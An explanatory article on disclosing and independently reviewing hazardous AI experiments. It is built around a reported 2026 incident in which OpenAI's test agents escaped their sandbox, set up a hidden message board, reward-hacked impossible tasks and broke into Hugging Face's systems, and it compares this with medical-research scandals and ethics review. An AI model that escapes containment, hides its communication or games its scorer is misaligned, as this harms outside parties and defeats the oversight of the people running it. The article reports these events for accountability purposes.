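# Disclosure and Independent Review of Hazardous AI Experiments, Training Runs and Evaluations

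## What makes an AI experiment hazardous, and who learns of it

Companies that develop artificial intelligence experiment on their models when they train them, test what they can do, and try out changes on users. Most of this work harms nobody, but some of it can hurt people outside the laboratory who never agreed to take part, such as the owner of a website that a model attacks during a test, or a user who receives an untried version of a chatbot. The organisation that runs the experiment usually holds the only full record of it. Unless outsiders can investigate, what they know depends on what the organisation notices and chooses to disclose.

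Outsiders can learn of such work, or have a say in it, in several ways. A committee may have to approve an experiment before it starts. Developers publish accounts of their tests, employees speak up, and strangers sometimes find traces of the work. Laws can require reports, investigators can come in after an accident, and outside evaluators can work inside the laboratory. Medicine built most of these arrangements for research on human subjects, largely after scandals. In AI they are newer and less consistent. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and the incident strained many of these arrangements at once.

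### Training runs, evaluations and trials

An *agent* is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. A chatbot that only writes text does harm through what people do with the text, but an agent can log in to services, send files and change settings, so its errors can directly affect other people's computers. Developers therefore usually run experimental agents in a *sandbox*, a computing environment meant to keep them away from outside systems. They also keep a *transcript* of each run, which records the agent's inputs, reasoning, actions and outputs.

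A *training run* is the process that produces or changes a model. In reinforcement learning, a common way to train agents, the model attempts a task many times, an automated scorer grades the attempts, and training makes highly graded behaviour more frequent. The scorer often checks the result but little of how the model reached it. An agent that uses a forbidden method can therefore score as well as one that solved the problem, and training then makes the forbidden method more frequent. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. OpenAI described it as a common problem in both training and evaluations in its technical report on the July attack.

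An episode from the same report shows how easily a training run can affect outsiders. On 13 May 2026, an agent in training with internet access needed a protein-data file to finish its task. When ordinary searches failed, it used somebody else's account on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the file. Nobody had told the agent to attack anything, but it stood to be rewarded for finishing the task.

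A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model can do serious harm, for instance by breaking into computers. Developers use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. Evaluators cannot measure how well a model hacks if it refuses every request to hack, so they often switch its safeguards off. These tests are hazardous by design, because evaluators instruct a capable model to attack a practice target after removing the protections in its public version. Everyone else's safety then depends almost entirely on the sandbox.

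In a *deployment trial*, a developer tests a model, or a change to it, on real users or in real settings. Suppose a company gives a new version of its chatbot to one user in a hundred and compares their behaviour with that of the rest. The company can't run this trial in a sandbox, because it measures what happens when people use the chatbot. A more agreeable version may also be more ready to endorse a user's plan to stop taking a medicine. That user probably doesn't know there are two versions and can't compare them, so the harm may go unnoticed unless the developer checks for it.

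### Telling, checking and the people who need to know

*Disclosure* means telling someone outside the organisation what it did or what happened. *Independent review* means examination of the work, before, during or after it takes place, by people the organisation does not direct. Either can exist without the other. A company can publish a candid account of an accident that no outsider has checked. An outside reviewer can also read every transcript after promising to keep the findings secret. That review may make the next experiment safer, but it leaves the public uninformed.

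Several groups also need to learn of a hazardous experiment, starting with people inside the organisation itself. OpenAI's on-call staff learned in late June that agents under test had improvised a message board inside the company's network. In early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know of the board or understand what its traffic meant. Affected parties are the next most urgent to tell, because they have to change passwords and repair systems. Disclosure also matters to regulators and police, who can demand records, and to other developers, who run similar tests, often with the same software, and may have the same weakness.

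The public has the least immediate use for technical detail but bears the remaining risk, and it cannot tell whether a year without disclosures was a year without incidents. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported in July 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only developers of the most advanced models to have publicly disclosed containment failures, and noted that this did not show that Google DeepMind, Meta or the others had avoided them.

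### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The company tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, with reduced safeguards, alongside a research model that it had trained for persistence and for working with other agents and never intended to release. The evaluation launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposedly isolated from the rest. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible.

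OpenAI had already had warnings. On 26 May, agents in training runs reached the internet against OpenAI's rules, and an internal team noticed around that time. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' activity knocked out a server that many experiments shared, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server, tightened some controls and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

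From 8 July, agents again got past the controls that separated them from one another and from the internet. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a new message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an inquiry by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

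The agents entered Hugging Face's live production systems on 11 July. In under 13 hours they went from running commands on one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. By 13 July they had run code on 41 of the company's data-processing workers (programs that prepare datasets for display) and downloaded four private code repositories. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quoted Hugging Face's finding that the agents had opened only five customer datasets, all apparently related to the hacking tests. He also asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the main US computer-crime law, and compared the case with the Morris worm, a 1988 program that also began as an experiment and escaped.

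The published accounts differ on the agents' motives. OpenAI's first statement described models so fixated on the test that they set out to steal its solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, and that many had already judged their tasks impossible and were looking for a way to fake a pass. The later account is based on more evidence, about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' reasoning, although the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI tools that they called often unreliable. The difference matters for designing safeguards because hiding the answers would not have removed the motive that Wijk and colleagues describe.

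Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, announced that the company's own monitoring had caught the intrusion "earlier this week", that an autonomous AI system had carried it out from start to finish, and that the company had informed law enforcement. Hugging Face did not know whose model was responsible. The attacker's tools ran without safeguards, but Hugging Face's investigators first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models whose safeguards blocked the work because they could not tell a defender from an attacker.

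OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about agents attacking its internal systems, which was not part of the break-in at Hugging Face. Responders stopped the evaluation. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. As *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) highlights, Hugging Face had already cancelled credentials on OpenAI's list because the intruder had used them, and this is how OpenAI learned that the intruder was its own agents.

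OpenAI (2026) publicly disclosed the intrusion on 21 July. The announcement credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the intrusion on its side, and said OpenAI's security team had found the anomalous activity internally. This was accurate, but the announcement omitted that OpenAI's alert came six days after the break-in had ended and that the decisive match came from the victim. Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported the delay later that month in The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the reporting contained "several inaccuracies" but did not respond when asked to describe them. OpenAI's own chronology later confirmed the delay.

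On August 4, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the breach, according to Stan (2026) in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*. The next day, OpenAI gave a talk at Black Hat, a security conference, and first disclosed the agents' secret message board, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also traced the trouble back to May in the talk. On August 26, OpenAI published its technical report, and METR and Redwood Research published theirs. It also emerged that day that OpenAI had known since late May that models under test were reaching the open internet, according to Metz and Stone in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

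OpenAI had revised its account several times by then. An update of 28 July, for instance, added that agents had used four accounts on four other outside services. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, argued that such revisions do not show that public reporting failed, as long as each correction carries a date and nobody changes a claim silently. That seems right for facts that OpenAI was still working out, but less so for the warnings of May and June, which staff had seen at the time.

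### Four dates

Accounts of the attack give start dates ranging from May to 11 July, but they conflict less than they appear to because they date different events. Agents first used Hugging Face accounts on 13 May. OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents regained internet access on 8 July. Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions starts on 9 July, but according to the summary in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the activity inside Hugging Face's own systems lasted only about two and a half days. OpenAI's report and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, both give 11 to 13 July for the break-in itself.

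Four dates allow this case to be compared with others: when the event occurred, when someone detected it, when affected parties or regulators learned of it, and when the public did. The table lists them for the July break-in and for the agents' earlier activity on Hugging Face.

| | Break-in at Hugging Face | Earlier use of Hugging Face accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 11–13 July | From 13 May |
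| Detection | Hugging Face: about 13 July. OpenAI: 20 July, when it recognised its own agents | No known detection at the time; OpenAI described part of it after its investigation |
| Affected parties or authorities told | Hugging Face told law enforcement by 16 July; OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July | OpenAI told Hugging Face about further activity in September |
| Public told | 16 July (the intrusion); 21 July (OpenAI's role) | 26 August (one part); September (the rest) |

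The September entries come from Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany. He found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two user accounts in May and sent oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. Researchers who reviewed his evidence thought it looked like the agents were looking for a way into the servers, though nothing showed that they had succeeded. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event and had privately notified Hugging Face of his findings.

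The date OpenAI informed the authorities is not public. The FBI declined to comment when The National (2026) asked on 23 July whether the company had done so. An OpenAI spokesperson said in Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government bodies. An unnamed source in the same article said the contact began when OpenAI learned of the breach, which would put it between 20 and 23 July. Legal researchers at LawAI consider it "far from clear" whether any law required OpenAI to report.

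Other affected parties waited longer to be told. On 25 September, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About 'Misaligned' AI Model Activity*, OpenAI said it had notified dozens of organisations, including operators of government and university websites, after a wider review of its models' activity in training and evaluations. It still ranked the attack on Hugging Face as the most severe case it had found. In November, California's attorney general sued the company, alleging that it had told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents but had made only 27 public. No court has tested the claim. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. If the figures are correct, dozens of incidents known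 to regulators still have no date of public disclosure.

In the July break-in, OpenAI took nine days from the agents' entry to understand what had happened. It told Hugging Face on the day it did, and the public the next day. A team inside OpenAI noticed the internet access of 26 May almost at once, but the company first described it publicly ten weeks later. A reporting deadline that runs from discovery would probably have changed little about July, but if it had covered what staff saw in May, Hugging Face could have had more than a month's warning.

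## How abuses in medical research came to light

OpenAI's public accounts of its agents' behaviour came weeks or months after the events. In medical research the delay was often years, and in one case four decades, even though many of the researchers hid little and described their experiments in journals that any doctor could read. Newspapers also occasionally reported a death in an experiment.

*Dying for Science* (Lederer, 2015) describes how Americans reacted to deaths in medical experiments in the 1950s. In August 1951, a trainee doctor at the University of South Dakota mistakenly injected two paid volunteers with ten times the normal dose of methadone, and both died. The story ran on front pages across the country, but a coroner's jury cleared the doctor after an hour. When an 18-year-old student died the next year after receiving contaminated blood in a Seattle experiment, his father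 told reporters that he blamed nobody and hoped the research would continue. Each death looked like an isolated accident, and readers couldn't tell from one story how often researchers put people at risk, or how many of those people knew they were in an experiment.

### Beecher's 22 examples

Henry Beecher, a professor of anaesthesia research at Harvard Medical School, tried to show how common the problem was. His long scholarly article on research ethics, published in 1959, had drawn little attention, according to Harkness, Lederer and Wikler in *Laying ethical foundations for clinical research*. In March 1965 he spoke to journalists whom the drug company Upjohn had invited to a conference in Michigan. He described 18 experiments that he considered unethical and said he feared such breaches were almost universal.

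The day after Beecher's talk, two colleagues called a press conference and accused him of "gross and irresponsible exaggeration" (Oliva, Chekan and Barr, 2022, *Beecher’s Bombshell and the Complicated History of Informed Consent*). Beecher turned the talk into a paper with 50 examples, which the *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected. Six of the seven reviewers at the *New England Journal of Medicine* also opposed it, but the editor, Joseph Garland, overruled them and helped Beecher shorten it. The paper appeared in June 1966 as "Ethics and Clinical Research", with 22 examples.

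Beecher took his examples mainly from the medical literature. Editors had accepted many of these studies, other doctors had read them, and the federal government had funded many of them, but the patients often didn't know they were subjects. One study involved 408 charity patients with typhoid. TIME magazine's *The Ethics of Human Experiments* (1966) reported that researchers withheld the best available drug from 157 of the patients, of whom 36 died, while 20 of the 251 who received it died. At the treated group's death rate of about 8 percent, roughly 13 of the 157 would have died, so anyone could calculate from the published figures that withholding the drug caused about 23 deaths.

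Beecher's 22 examples could have been exceptions, so he also reviewed 100 consecutive studies that "an excellent journal" had published in 1964. Twelve seemed unethical to him. Rothman (1991), in *Strangers at the Bedside*, quotes his comment that the problem would be serious even if only a quarter of these, or three studies in a hundred, were truly unethical. The sample was small and Beecher was the only judge, but it was better evidence of frequency than the 22 examples because he couldn't pick which studies went into a consecutive run. The 12% rate was also far below the "almost universal" misconduct he had described to the journalists a year earlier.

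Beecher left out the researchers' names and the references to their papers. He said publicly that he wanted to draw attention to widespread practices, not single anyone out, but he conceded privately that a colleague at Harvard Law School had warned him that names could expose the researchers to lawsuits or prosecution. The journal's editors received a fully annotated copy and vouched for its accuracy, but Beecher refused to give the references to anyone else who asked.

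That made some of his charges hard to test. One example concerned servicemen with throat infections who did not receive penicillin, at least 25 of whom developed rheumatic fever. Beecher wrote that doctors knew penicillin could usually prevent the disease. TIME recognised the study as the work of Charles Rammelkamp, who had begun it in 1949, before anyone had established that penicillin was the best treatment. His team published its definitive results in 1954, so on this account Beecher had faulted Rammelkamp for ignoring something his own team was still establishing. The rebuttal does not address the complaint that the men never knew they were in an experiment. But readers could weigh the two points separately only because TIME had identified the study.

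Other critics objected that Beecher was judging the 1950s by the standards of a later time. Rothman replied that if research ethics had been so undeveloped, it is hard to see why outsiders were shocked when they read about the experiments. The Nuremberg Code, which judges drew up in 1947 after the trial of Nazi doctors, had already required the voluntary consent of every subject. But Oliva and colleagues note that most Americans thought it applied to war criminals and had little to do with their own researchers.

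Beecher's list also left out experiments of his own, an omission his critics at the time do not seem to have raised. In the 1950s he had tested LSD and other drugs on people who did not know what they were taking, in secret research for the US military and intelligence agencies. According to Harvard Magazine's *Brief life of Henry Knowles Beecher, anesthetist and late-blooming ethicist*, he never publicly acknowledged this beyond a remark in 1965 that people could have criticised earlier work in his laboratory. Historians still disagree about whether he was a hypocrite or had changed his mind. Such a list is hard to rely on because its compiler decides what to leave out.

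### How much the article changed

Historians disagree about how much the article contributed to federal rules. Harkness and colleagues say it played a significant role, while Miller and Lantos (2016), in *Editors’ Introduction*, write more cautiously that it "helped pave the way". *Trends in the Use of Common Words and Patient-Centric Language*, a study of the titles of medical articles, goes furthest and attributes the spread of regulation directly to Beecher. But it dates the start of that regulation to February 1966, four months before his article came out.

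*The Public Health Service Guidelines Governing Research Involving Human Subjects* (Frankel, 1972) gives the most detailed account of that first rule and draws on interviews with the officials involved. Their worry started inside the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research. The NIH had required committee review of some experiments at its own hospital since 1953, but it left researchers elsewhere to their own judgment. In 1962, an NIH-funded survey went to 86 university departments of medicine. Of the 52 that replied, nine had a written procedure for clinical research, and only two of those procedures covered clinical research in general.

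In 1963 two doctors at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn injected live cancer cells into 22 elderly patients without telling them the cells were cancerous. Federal money had helped pay for the work, and after the scandal broke, officials began to ask what the government would say in court. At a meeting of the agency's advisory council in September 1965, one participant predicted that the Public Health Service, the NIH's parent body, would "look pretty bad" because it had no means of even knowing about such problems. The council passed a resolution in December, and on 8 February 1966 the Surgeon General ordered that no new grant for research on people would go ahead without prior review by a committee of the researcher's institution.

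Beecher's article came too late to have produced this order. Frankel concludes that the momentum was already strong when it appeared. Beecher may still have had some influence earlier, since he gave his talk to the journalists six months before the council met and several large newspapers covered it. After the article was published, members of Congress wrote to the NIH to ask what it intended to do, so the article probably made it harder for officials to retreat from the rule they had already written. Beecher himself thought that a conscientious investigator protected patients better than a review committee did.

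The Brooklyn case also shows how little a finding of misconduct could affect the careers of those responsible. New York's regents, who license the state's doctors, found both men guilty of fraud or deceit and put them on probation for a year. One of them, Chester Southam, became vice president of the American Association for Cancer Research in 1967 and president the next year, according to the *ACHRE Report* by the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, a presidential inquiry in the 1990s.

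### Pappworth names the investigators

Maurice Pappworth, a London physician, made his living by tutoring junior doctors for their examinations after hospitals turned him down for senior posts. Through them, he learned of experiments on hospital patients. He published an essay about such experiments in 1962 and expanded it in 1967 into a book, *Human Guinea Pigs*, which criticised some 200 research projects in Britain and the United States. He gave the researchers' names and institutions, which Beecher would not do.

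Pappworth's index listed Franz Ingelfinger, later editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, who had passed catheters into patients' liver veins without properly explaining why. In his 1975 essay *The Unethical in Medical Ethics*, Ingelfinger admitted that doctors now frowned on this, and wrote that "Pappworths are nevertheless essential if moral climates are to be changed." He also warned that people who accuse in public may not have all the facts, or may misjudge which procedures will turn out to be useful. For example, Pappworth had attacked X-ray imaging of the heart's arteries because doctors could do little about the disease it revealed. Ingelfinger added that newspapers print the accusation on the front page and the exoneration among the advertisements.

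An accuser who gives sources can also be checked. A magazine article on prison research had opened with an anonymous scientist's remark that convicts were cheaper experimental material than chimpanzees. The quotation came from Pappworth, who attributed it to a column in the *British Medical Journal* of January 1963. Ingelfinger read that month's columns, did not find the remark, and learned from the columnist that he had never written it. Ordinary readers could not check Beecher's 22 examples this way because they had no references to follow.

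Pappworth named people, but Harkness and colleagues judge that Beecher's gentler approach had more immediate influence on how doctors conducted research. They point out that the profession saw Beecher as one of its elite and Pappworth as an outsider, so it is hard to say how much of the difference came from the naming. Pappworth's book helped prompt changes in the regulation of human research in the 1970s. The Royal College of Physicians made him a fellow only in 1993, a year before his death.

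### Whether journals should print unethical research

Beecher ended his article by asking editors to refuse to publish improperly obtained data, however valuable. Researchers gain little from an experiment they can't publish, so refusal ought to discourage similar experiments. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for research on people, came to include the same rule.

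Ingelfinger tried to follow it at the *New England Journal of Medicine* and found that most submissions fell somewhere between acceptable and outrageous. He gave the example of a trial of a gallstone drug in which even the patients on the placebo would undergo two liver biopsies. Editors could also disagree about the best-known cases. At Willowbrook, a New York state institution, Saul Krugman's team had deliberately given hepatitis to children with intellectual disabilities to study the disease and work towards a vaccine. In 1971 a doctor wrote to the *Lancet* that the work was unjustifiable. The *Lancet*'s editors agreed with him, while those of *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* defended Krugman, according to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments.

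Opponents of refusal would publish any scientifically sound study with an editorial explaining what was wrong with it. *The publication of ethically uncertain research* reports the argument that refusing such papers gives the false impression that nobody does such work any more. Beecher's own article supports this view more than it supports his request that editors refuse them. If editors had refused every unethical study since the war, he would have found very few to count, even if the experiments had continued. Refusals might have stopped some experiments, but it is hard to know how many because there has been little research on what editors do with such papers. Publishing a study with a critical editorial rewards the researcher but leaves evidence that others can find. An editor who refuses a paper could avoid that reward and still preserve the evidence by reporting the study to the researcher's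 institution or a regulator.

### Tuskegee

In 1932 the Public Health Service began to observe about 400 Black men with syphilis in Macon County, Alabama, to learn what the disease does without treatment. It planned to stop after six months but continued for 40 years. *Evolution of informed consent in research* describes how the men, most of them poor sharecroppers, received medical examinations, meals and burial insurance. Doctors did not tell them they had syphilis, and many believed they were being treated for "bad blood". The researchers withheld penicillin even after it became the standard cure in the 1940s. Hugging Face's engineers could see an intruder in their own systems, but these men had no comparable way to discover what was happening to them.

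Doctors outside the Tuskegee syphilis study could read about it while it was still running. The Public Health Service published its first results in 1936, with "Untreated Syphilis" in the title, and about a dozen papers followed. In 1965 Irwin Schatz, a heart specialist in Detroit, read one of them and wrote to its authors in protest, but nobody answered. Doctors were the people best able to see what was wrong with the study, yet hardly any of them had objected in the three decades since the first results appeared.

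The complaint that eventually had an effect came from Peter Buxtun, who interviewed venereal-disease patients for the Public Health Service in San Francisco and heard colleagues there talk about the study. According to James Jones's history *Bad Blood* (1981), Buxtun sent for the agency's reports on the study, wrote to his superiors in 1966 to object on ethical grounds, and wrote again in 1968 after they dismissed his first letter. In 1969 the agency chose a panel made up almost entirely of doctors to consider whether the study should continue. The panel decided that it should, without hearing from any of the men in the study.

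By then the Public Health Service had rules that might have stopped the observation in Alabama. Its order of February 1966 covered research it paid others to do. In October 1967 it extended similar requirements to its own research, which it had to apply to itself. The observation went on for almost five more years.

In 1972 Buxtun, who had already left the agency, gave his documents to a reporter he knew at the Associated Press. The AP passed the story to another of its reporters, Jean Heller. It ran in the *Washington Star* on 25 July and on the front page of the *New York Times* the next day. Medical journals had published the facts since 1936, but Heller's story reached readers who did not share the profession's assumptions, and she reported that the men were still going untreated. The health department appointed an outside panel within weeks and ended the study by the end of the year.

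Ingelfinger thought the study "dreadfully wrong" but was uneasy about the outcry. He asked who could be sure that he would have told the Public Health Service in 1933, or even in 1953, that it was committing an outrage. That's a fair question about those years, but by the late 1960s Schatz and Buxtun had made almost exactly that objection to the researchers and the agency. Officials who let the study continue can't claim that nobody saw the problem at the time.

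Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings in 1971, before the Tuskegee story broke, on a national commission for the ethics of medical research, but no law followed. In 1973, after the story, senators introduced several competing proposals. Jacob Javits wanted to turn the health department's existing policy into binding regulation. Hubert Humphrey proposed a separate federal board to oversee research much as the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees the stock market, which would have taken decisions about research away from the agency that funded it. The National Research Act of July 1974 was closer to Javits's idea. According to a timeline from Missouri Western State University, it required the department to put its protections into federal regulations. The act also created a temporary national commission to work out ethical principles and gave a legal basis to the local review committees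 now called institutional review boards.

### The radiation experiments

Beecher and Pappworth could list only experiments that researchers had published or colleagues had described. During the Cold War the US government also funded secret radiation research. In November 1993 the *Albuquerque Tribune* identified several of the hospital patients whom government-funded doctors had injected with plutonium in the 1940s without their knowledge. In January 1994 President Clinton appointed 14 private citizens to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments to investigate such experiments conducted between 1944 and 1974. He ordered federal agencies to hand over all relevant documents, including secret ones.

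The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments read hundreds of thousands of documents and had some of the most important declassified. Its *Executive Summary and Guide to Final Report* puts the number of government-sponsored experiments at nearly 4,000. Most gave subjects, mainly adults, small amounts of radioactive tracer, and the committee thought the adults were unlikely to have been harmed. But some tracer studies raised children's risk of thyroid cancer by more than doctors would accept today, and in several other studies patients died soon after high doses. The government also deliberately released radiation into the environment several hundred times. At least several hundred uranium miners died of lung cancer while officials studied them without requiring ventilation in the mines or adequately warning them.

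The committee found that officials withheld information partly for national security, but also to avoid embarrassment and lawsuits, and because they feared that the public would misunderstand their programmes and turn against them. As a result, some people lost the chance to seek redress. In a related case from the Army's drug research, Harold Blauer died after a New York psychiatric institute gave him an experimental drug. The state settled with his family for $18,000 in 1955. The Army secretly paid half, and the institute never disclosed the Army's involvement.

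The American Institute of Physics (AIP 1995) quoted the committee's view that the radiation had probably done less damage than the secrecy and the later failures to deal honestly with the public. The committee based this view on the information available, and it can hardly apply to the miners. The committee recommended a personal apology and compensation for people from whom the government had hidden the facts to avoid embarrassment or liability, where this had deprived them of the chance to pursue a grievance. It also warned that the government could still conduct research on people in secret.

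This was the strongest access any of these inquiries had, and it came 20 to 50 years late. Some collections of records had disappeared, evidently lost or destroyed. For the great majority of the experiments, the committee found only fragments, usually without the subjects' names or doses, so it studied eight groups of cases instead of trying to review every experiment. The investigators of the attack on Hugging Face could read agents' transcripts within weeks because OpenAI still had the files.

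## Ethics committees, and why most AI trials fall outside them

Institutional review boards (IRBs) must approve the studies they oversee before those studies start, so they can protect participants whom an inquiry like the one into the radiation experiments would reach too late. IRBs now oversee most medical research in the United States and much of its psychology and social science, but hardly any of the experiments that AI companies run. Whether the law on IRB review applies depends mainly on who pays for a study and what the researchers want to learn, and much less on how badly the study could hurt someone.

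### How medicine reviews research

The national commission set up after Tuskegee finished the Belmont Report in April 1979. The report, which the US health department (HHS) hosts as *Read the Belmont Report*, sets out three principles. *Respect for persons* means that people should decide freely and with adequate information whether to take part, and that those who can't decide for themselves need protection. *Beneficence* requires researchers to maximise possible benefits and minimise possible harms. *Justice* concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gains from it, and at Tuskegee these were different people.

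The commission also had to separate research from ordinary medical practice, which it defined as treatment designed solely for the good of an individual patient. It defined research as work that tests a hypothesis and adds to general knowledge. A doctor who tries something new on one patient is not automatically doing research, though the commission wanted radically new procedures to be formally studied early. It thought a committee should review any activity that had an element of research.

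The main regulations are the Common Rule, a policy that the Environmental Protection Agency and 14 other federal departments and agencies have adopted since 1991, according to *Definitions* in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations. *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), the version in the Code of Federal Regulations, assigns approval to IRBs. An IRB needs at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. One person can meet the last two requirements, so the institution's own staff can hold all the other seats. Members with a conflicting interest in a study may not help review it.

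To approve a study, the board must find that the researchers have minimised the risks to subjects and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the benefits and the value of the knowledge. It also checks that subjects are chosen fairly, that the researchers will obtain informed consent or qualify for a waiver, and that they have adequate plans for safety monitoring and privacy where these matter. Under the rule, boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge. A board reviewing a study of persuasive chatbots would therefore consider harm to the participants, but not what a propagandist could later do with the results.

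After approving a study, the board can send someone to observe it, and it reviews riskier studies at least once a year. It can suspend or end its approval if researchers break its conditions or subjects suffer unexpected serious harm. The institution's officials can block a study that the board approved, but they can't approve one that it refused. The FDA, which regulates drugs and medical devices, wrote matching rules for boards that apply to trials of these products, whoever funds them.

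An IRB rarely sees results as they come in, so large trials often have a *data monitoring board* as well. In many trials neither doctors nor patients know who is taking the drug and who is taking the placebo, so they can't tell if one group is dying faster. The monitoring board, whose members don't run the trial, compares the groups periodically and can recommend stopping the trial.

Repeated checks also make false alarms more likely. If a drug does nothing, one test at the usual 5 percent threshold will wrongly suggest an effect one time in 20, but at least one of five such tests on accumulating data will do so about one time in seven. Researchers therefore fix a *stopping rule* in advance. Under a common rule, a trial stops early only if chance would produce the result less than one time in 1,000, and the final analysis can then use a threshold of almost 5 percent.

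In the 1980s, doctors widely prescribed encainide and flecainide after heart attacks because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which often precede sudden death. In 1989 the monitoring board of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial recommended stopping both drugs, after patients had been in the trial for an average of ten months. Of the 730 patients taking them, 56 had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo. No individual doctor could have seen this difference, since some heart patients die without taking the drugs.

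Researchers must also report harm while a trial is running. The sponsor of a US drug trial has 15 days to tell the FDA of a serious and unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused, and seven days if the reaction was fatal or life-threatening.

*Trial registration* lets outsiders know that a trial exists even if the sponsor never publishes the results. Researchers enter the trial in a public register, along with what they plan to measure, before they enrol anyone. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) showed the need for this by comparing the FDA's files on 74 trials with what medical journals published. The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. Of the other 36 trials, 22 never appeared and 11 appeared in a form that made the outcome look positive.

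In 2004 leading medical editors announced that they would stop publishing trials that researchers had not registered at the start. The number of trials on the main US register rose by 73 percent between May and October 2005, when the policy took effect. Beecher had asked editors to refuse unethical studies, but they struggled to agree on which studies were unethical, whereas an editor can check a registration number in a minute.

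### Evidence on how well review works

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) that neither the FDA nor the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which enforces the health department's rules, had assessed how well IRBs protect people. The United States had about 2,300 IRBs at some 1,800 organisations. The FDA carried out an average of 133 inspections a year. OHRP aimed for three or four routine inspections a year, so it would need more than 400 years to visit every organisation. These inspections check whether boards follow the regulations, which is easier to establish than whether they protect participants.

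There is better evidence on consistency and delay. *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (Lee Green and colleagues, 2006) describes how review boards at 43 sites of the US veterans' health system handled the same low-risk study. The study qualified for a quick review by a single board member, but only ten sites reviewed it that way. Another 31 required review by the full board, one exempted the study, and one rejected it as too risky. Boards took between 52 and 798 days, with a median of 286, and most of the changes they asked for were to the wording of the consent form.

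Some of that variation may reflect real differences between sites, but it's hard to see how the same study could be both exempt and too dangerous to allow. To reduce the problem, the current Common Rule requires most US studies that span several institutions to use a single board. This saves time but removes the second opinion. In 2009 GAO investigators sent three commercial boards a fictitious trial of a surgical gel, designed to look dangerous. Two boards refused it, but the third approved it, and a real sponsor would have needed only that one approval.

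Commercial boards have become more important since then. GAO found that boards independent of any research institution handled 25 percent of the FDA-regulated drug research it examined in 2012 and 48 percent in 2021. Two private-equity-backed companies did about 92 percent of the independent boards' drug reviews in 2021, according to Mad in America's *Investigation Spotlights Rise of For-Profit Ethics Boards in Research*. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2023) argued that private-equity ownership worsens conflicts of interest. A board that depends on sponsors' fees has a reason to please them, though university boards also review studies that bring their universities money and prestige.

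Approval of a gene-therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania did not protect Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a mild form of a rare liver disorder. The university's board, the FDA and an NIH advisory committee had all reviewed the trial before he joined it in September 1999. He died four days after doctors infused a modified virus into his liver. FDA investigators found that the team had treated him although his blood ammonia exceeded the limit in the approved plan, and had failed to promptly report serious reactions in earlier patients. The consent form he signed did not mention that monkeys had died after high doses of a similar virus. The university settled with the government in 2005 without admitting wrongdoing.

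Harkness and colleagues note that Beecher had doubted researchers could obtain "consent in any fully informed sense", but Gelsinger's case was simpler, because one sentence could have given him the missing information. After his death, the NIH asked other teams using the same type of virus for their records. The rules required the teams to report serious adverse events promptly, but they had done so for only 39 of the 691 they had seen. The boards had judged the plans on paper and afterwards depended on researchers to tell them what went wrong. According to Arnold Ventures' *Institutional Review Board (IRB) Accountability and Oversight*, regulators in turn rely largely on the boards to report their own violations.

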